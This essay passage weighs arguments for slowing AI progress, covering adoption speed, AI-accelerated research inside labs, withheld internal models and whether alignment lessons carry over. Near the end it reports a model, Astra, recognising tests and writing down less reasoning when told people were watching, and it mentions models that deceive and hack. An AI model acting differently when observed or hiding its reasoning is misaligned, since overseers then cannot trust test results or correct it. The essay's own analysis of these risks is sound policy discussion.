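Some of this disputes the September essay more than Amodei's whole position. In November he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, and he asked for laws that would let the government block dangerous training as well as releases. But Anthropic already decides what outsiders see. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* praises Anthropic for letting evaluators in but says they haven't received the full access it promised, partly because companies want to protect their trade secrets.

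A government would first have to decide what to limit. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, says that supporters and opponents of pacing argue past each other because they haven't agreed on what it means. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. A government could instead limit inputs, which are easier to count. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies could be required to spend, for example, 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on published safety research, leaving 5% for making AI more capable.

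Slower AI research could postpone cures for diseases. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But people have barely begun to use the AI systems that already exist, and Semafor's *View* argues that today's capabilities could produce years of innovation and growth even if development stopped now.

### AI as normal technology

In "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that society needs to slow AI research, because they think the slow adoption of AI already provides much of the time to adapt that a slowdown would. A hospital, for example, can't safely let an AI system diagnose patients just because it does well in a laboratory. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis missed two-thirds of cases when researchers checked it in a hospital.

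If AI spreads slowly, institutions have time, and they can best use it to build resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. Banks can improve their defences, governments can hire people who understand AI, and hospitals can plan for outages. Narayanan and Kapoor also fear that drastic restrictions would concentrate AI in a few hands and make society more fragile.

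In November 2026 they restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take automated AI research seriously, though they don't assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They still think that how quickly AI has effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with answers that a computer can check, where it does very well, and its performance on open-ended tasks. They call resilience the most neglected defence.

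This is a strong answer to forecasts that AI will replace most workers within a year or two of learning to do their jobs. But institutions may not use the extra time, as Europe's unfinished AI standards show. Slow adoption by hospitals and employers also doesn't protect anyone from criminals, who can use AI without an institution's approval.

A different approach would match the growth of AI to the time society takes to adjust, perhaps five to ten years for a large change. Suppose schools, courts and employers can absorb a tenfold increase in the length of tasks that AI completes alone in that time. The doubling time of AI's abilities would then have to be:

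doubling time = adjustment period / log₂(10)

A tenfold increase over five to ten years means doubling every 18 to 36 months. On the long-run trend, doubling takes about seven months, which produces an increase of about 380 times in five years. Progress would therefore have to slow to between two-fifths and one-fifth of its present pace, a far larger slowdown than any company has offered. The tenfold figure is a guess, and no single pace would suit everyone, since a bank may adapt within a year while a medical school takes ten. But the calculation shows how large the mismatch between progress and adaptation could be.

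### Research that outruns diffusion

Slow diffusion protects society much less if AI laboratories are the first workplaces that AI transforms. Anthropic can use its own models for research without having to persuade a hospital or wait for a software supplier. AI could therefore speed up its own development while most employers are still deciding how to use the previous year's models.

There is now some evidence that this has begun. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. In a November report, they concluded that AI development there was going roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Their estimates ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public version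 to protect its secrets.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues the opposite from data on real work at OpenAI and Google. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete reliably grew much more slowly between June and October than prominent forecasts implied. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because METR measured scores on well-defined tests at Anthropic, while the OpenAI and Google data cover messy daily work. If AI research depends mostly on the messy work, the acceleration may level off.

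Outsiders would have trouble seeing the difference, because companies keep their strongest models to themselves for a while. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that the pace of progress hasn't changed much. The acceleration becomes clear when internal models are included.

Faster progress also widens the gap between withheld models and public ones. If AI's abilities double every seven months, a model that a company withholds for six months is 1.8 times as capable as the one people can use. If they double every three and a half months, it is 3.3 times as capable. People would then be adapting to systems far weaker than the ones shaping the next generation of AI.

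A waiting period on internal use would narrow this gap, because the public may get a model before the company uses it for research. The AI Futures Project suggests a much longer wait, with only models that finished training at least nine months earlier allowed to help with AI research.

### A slower route to the same endpoint

Yudkowsky and Soares object that even a slowdown may only delay the disaster. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they distinguish the time before AI can kill everyone from the time after. Engineers can learn from failures only before that point, but their methods have to work after it. If nobody has solved alignment by then, it makes no difference whether the world took five years or fifteen to get there. They want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, not just slow it.

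The conclusion depends on whether extra time makes a solution more likely. If researchers have a chance *h* of solving alignment in any given year, their chance of solving it within *T* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. With *h* at 5%, having seven years instead of five raises the chance from 23% to 30%. With *h* at 0.5%, it rises only from 2.5% to 3.4%. Amodei's hopes for an extra year or two require *h* to be about as high as in the first case, or higher. Yudkowsky and Soares think the world is closer to the second case.

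A slowdown could also change the outcome without solving alignment, if a few years of alarming but survivable failures persuaded governments to stop AI development. That again depends on people treating the failures as warnings.

### Which lessons carry over

Amodei's comparison with bacteria raises a problem for his plan. He thinks the models of 2023 could have taught researchers little about those of 2026. If progress is now twice as fast, an equally large change could take only a year and a half, and much of what researchers learn from today's models might be as little help by 2028. He could reply that today's models already deceive, hack and act together, so stronger ones will do more of the same. That may be true, but he can't know it yet.

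Some lessons from weaker AI systems have carried over to stronger ones. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots by having people choose the better of two short clips of the robots' behaviour. Developers later used the same basic method to make chatbots follow instructions, although chatbots are far more capable than those robots. The method works well where people can judge the result, which becomes difficult when an AI system knows more than they do.

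Tests have carried over less well. Researchers could once assume that a model behaved in a test much as it would elsewhere. Rodriguez says that Astra recognised about half the time that it was in a test, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that people were reading. Its good behaviour in tests was therefore weaker evidence than the same behaviour from an older model. Stronger models can also have problems that take longer to appear, such as those that develop when many agents work together or one agent works for weeks. For this reason, annawang (2026) suggests in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that waiting periods should grow longer.

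Lessons about how society can prepare for AI may stay useful longer than lessons about particular models. A hospital that has practised working without its computers doesn't have to start again with each new model, and neither does a government that has learned to inspect a laboratory. These preparations would help with misuse and accidents, but they would not control a superintelligence. Controlling one would also require lessons from earlier models to apply to it.
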